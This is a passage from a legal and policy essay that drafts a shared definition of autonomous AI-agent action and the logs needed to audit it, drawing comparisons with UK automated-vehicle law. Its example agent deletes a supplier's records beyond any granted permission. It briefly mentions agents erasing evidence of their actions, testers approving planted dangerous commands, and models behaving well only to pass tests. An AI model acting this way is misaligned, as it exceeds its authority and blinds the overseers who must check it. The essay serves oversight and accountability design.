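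The record needs two entries for authority, one for what the operator decided to allow and one for what the software permits. The purchasing agent's login let it delete a supplier's stock records, though nobody had decided to allow that. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. The record should therefore also name the person who granted each permission.

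### Each action

A shared definition should count only actions that change something outside the system. An agent that reads 10,000 web pages may do less harm than one that sends a single payment, but counting every step would make the first look riskier.

For each action, the record should state who can undo it, until when and at what cost, because "reversible" alone is too vague. A supplier might let the manufacturer cancel an order for free until the parts leave the warehouse, while a deleted record can be restored only if someone kept a copy. The operator could work this out in advance for each type of action.

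The record should also show whether a human could have stopped the action in time, separately from whether a human approved it. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Cars that hand control back to a person raise the same problem. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of the joint report, sets three conditions for expecting a person who isn't watching the road to take over:

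- The alert must be clear and must not rely on sight and hearing alone.
- The person must have enough time to understand the situation.
- The car must reduce the danger if the person does not respond.

These conditions would also work for agents. A clerk must notice the payment request and see what the payment is for, and must have time to check it. If the clerk is asleep, the payment must wait. An agent that pays after 30 seconds without a reply would fail the third condition and probably the second.

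The amount of time needed is harder to settle. The UN rules for automated lane-keeping set a minimum of ten seconds, but the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission found too little evidence to recommend a figure and left the regulator to evaluate each manufacturer's case. Operators of AI agents could gather better evidence by testing reviewers with planted requests at different speeds.

A person may also receive control too late. The commissions gave the example of a person who takes over after a car has turned the wrong way into a one-way street, but can't avoid a collision. They recommended a defence for a driver who could not reasonably have prevented the offence. Similarly, an employee who gets an alert after the purchasing agent has placed 40 orders could not have stopped them, even if the log records an immediate response.

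### The effects of a whole run

Each of the purchasing agent's orders was below its €50,000 limit, but together they came to 48 times that amount. The definition must therefore be based on the total effects of a run, which starts with an instruction and ends when the agent finishes or someone stops it.

Some agents run for months, and an operator could make any total look small by restarting the agent every hour. Runs with a common cause should therefore count together. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* similarly allows an accident to include "two or more causally related accidents". If the purchasing agent misread one forecast and ordered parts from it all night, the 62 orders would count as one sequence even if the software restarted at midnight.

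The totals should stay separate for each kind of effect, such as money committed, records deleted and people affected. Combining them into a single score would require deciding how many deleted records are as bad as an injury.

### Logs that an outsider can check

Logs can easily omit important facts, as vehicle data recorders show. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission reported that the event recorders the EU was about to require in new cars would not register a collision with a pedestrian. The UN lane-keeping rules required a second recorder for automated driving. It had to record when the system was switched on or off, but not the car's location. The commissions recommended adding location because an insurer needs to confirm that the car was at the scene.

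Even that may not explain an accident. A study for the British standards body BSI recommended recording what the car detected, how it classified each object and how it expected the object to move. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of the instruction, the data it used, each command it sent, the result, and what was on the reviewer's screen.

The agent must not be able to change the log of its actions, because an agent that can delete a supplier's stock records might also delete the evidence that it did so.

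Logs must also be kept long enough to be available when someone makes a claim. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended keeping vehicle data for 39 months, to cover the usual three-year limit on claims and three more months for the insurer to request the data. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, so a company could lawfully delete an agent's logs before anyone makes a claim.

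An outsider doesn't need to see all of an agent's records. Rules under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* may require companies to share data with public authorities or insurers, but the rules must specify the purpose. Sharing data about agents needs a similar limit, since a full log of the purchasing agent's work would reveal the manufacturer's prices and suppliers.

### A draft definition

A definition that meets these requirements could read as follows:

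1. A system is everything that works together on a task, including models, software, tools, permissions and other agents.
2. An action is anything the system does that changes something outside it.
3. An action is autonomous if no person had a real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. The opportunity is real only if the person knew about the action, could see what it would do, had time to judge it and had the power to prevent it.
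4. Actions that follow from the same instruction or cause count together. Their combined effect is autonomous to the extent that it occurred before any person had a real opportunity to stop the sequence.
5. For each run, the operator records what the system could do when tested, what it was allowed to do, what it did, the total effects of each kind, and which of them someone can still undo. An independent reviewer must be able to check the record.

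The third point sets a stricter standard for oversight than Blycha and colleagues' definition, under which an AI agent acts "without a human approving each action". A careless click might count as approval under their wording, but not as a real opportunity under the draft if the person had two seconds to decide. The draft is also more specific than Osmond and Jego's "minimal human intervention", though a court could still have to decide how much time a person needed.

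The draft doesn't mention AI, because a fixed-rule script can do the same damage as an AI agent. A legislator who wants to regulate only AI can add that condition. Without it, the draft still excludes some unattended software. A standing order for rent, for example, isn't autonomous under the third point, because the account holder knows about each payment in advance and can cancel it.

### The purchasing agent under the draft

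The table applies the draft to the original failure and its three variants.

| Case | Individual orders or decisions | Combined effect | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval below €50,000 | All 62 orders are autonomous | €2.4 million, all autonomous | Autonomous |
| An employee approves every order | None is autonomous, if the employee could judge each one | Autonomous if the employee could not see the total | Autonomous |
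| A fixed-rule script places the orders | All 62 are autonomous | €2.4 million, all autonomous | Autonomous |
| The agent rejects job applicants | All 62 rejections are autonomous, if nobody could check them first | 62 people rejected | None |

The definition needs a separate test for the combined effect, as the second case shows. The employee could have stopped any single order but couldn't see the night's total, and so had no real opportunity to stop the spending as a whole. From the record, the manufacturer would see that it needed a running total and not just more approvals.

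Suppose the manufacturer had made the agent pause before its orders exceeded €200,000 and wait for an employee to review the total. The combined autonomous effect would have been less than €200,000, no matter how many orders the employee then allowed, but the deletion would still have been autonomous.

The draft works less well for recommendations. If the agent only scores applicants and a manager rejects them, the agent may not have changed anything outside itself. But under the SCHUFA judgment, a score that largely determines the outcome can itself be a decision. The draft therefore can't replace the test in Article 22 of the GDPR, though its records could show how long managers spent on each application and how often they departed from the score. The draft also fits poorly with cases like Air Canada's, where the chatbot misled a passenger without changing any booking.

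### Shared measurements and separate thresholds

The main objection to a shared definition is that laws, insurance policies and safety tests have different purposes, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least two of the three. An evaluator checking a model for danger before release should count what the model could do alone, even if no customer will allow it. An insurer deciding a claim needs to know what happened. A legislator protecting job applicants may care more about what the system is for than about how closely anyone watches it.

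Contracts, statutes and safety evaluations can use the same measurements while setting different thresholds. In their work on self-driving cars, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission treated the required level of safety as a political question. They recommended that ministers set the standard and that a regulator collect the data to measure cars against it. The people they consulted suggested standards ranging from 5% to 75% better than human drivers, and a regulator could use the same accident data to test cars against any of these.

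Ministers have not yet settled how safe self-driving cars must be. In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* proposed that the cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. When an earlier government suggested the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

Different parties could apply their own thresholds to the same record of an agent's actions. Using the purchasing agent's log, an insurer might cover autonomous losses up to €250,000 per run. A regulator might require a report whenever an agent destroys another company's data, regardless of the data's value. A city buying the same agent might prohibit any autonomous payment above €500 that it can't reverse.

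This reply has limits, because some measurements don't exist yet when a law has to be applied. Before a product's release, its developer has test results and planned permissions but no record of conduct. The Department for Transport faces the same problem with cars. For authorisation, it proposes principles based on behaviours it can test in advance, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Once the cars are on the road, it must also assess the whole fleet's performance each year. Laws that apply before release could use only the draft's entries for capability and authority, and applying the EU AI Act would also require information about intended purpose, which the draft doesn't record.

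A shared measurement can also become a threshold by accident. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission noticed that people often refer to J3016's summary tables instead of the full document. Many believe that only level 5 cars can complete a trip without human help, although a level 4 car can too if it stays within the conditions it was designed for. Separate entries would be harder to misuse this way than a single autonomy score.

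### Other proposals

Boddy and Joseph would use their proposed probes to regulate agency as a measurable property of a model. They also propose "agency sliders", which would adjust the model's internal activity until the probes show a chosen value between −1 and 1 for preference rigidity, independence or persistence. An agent in critical infrastructure might be set to low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it keeps working reliably.

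They suggest that regulators could use these measurements to require tests, set limits for particular industries and cap the level of agency. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores. They accept that their three dimensions may not be enough.

If the probes worked, they could provide a useful capability entry before release. They might also detect a model that behaves well in tests only to pass them, because the probes don't rely on the model's answers. But the scores alone would be a poor basis for an insurance premium, because they don't reflect an operator's spending limits. A low persistence setting also wouldn't necessarily have prevented the purchasing agent's loss, since each of its orders was a short task that met no obstacle.

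The OECD suggests future classifications could distinguish agents by their autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact. The draft would provide evidence on autonomy and impact, but it has no entry for how much an agent changes through use. Dated records of the system would show when someone replaced a component, but they might miss gradual changes unless they also covered the agent's stored memory.

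Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. This voluntary guidance advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions. It deals with authority more directly than the probes do. But it doesn't define a common measurement, so two companies could follow it and still keep logs that an insurer can't compare.

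In the United States, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which includes work on agents' security and identity. An identity standard could help with two of the draft's entries by establishing which agent acted and what its login permitted. It would not necessarily show who is legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would do this by linking each AI system to an identified legal person. The registry would also check the system's actions against legal rules while it runs.

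The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires something similar but simpler for cars. Each authorised vehicle must have a company with general responsibility for ensuring that it still satisfies the self-driving test, and a public register must name that company. Choosing a company would be harder for the purchasing agent. The software firm sold an agent that could run without a limit on total spending, and the manufacturer switched on automatic approval without setting a limit. A log could record both facts, but legislation or the companies' contract would have to specify which company is responsible.
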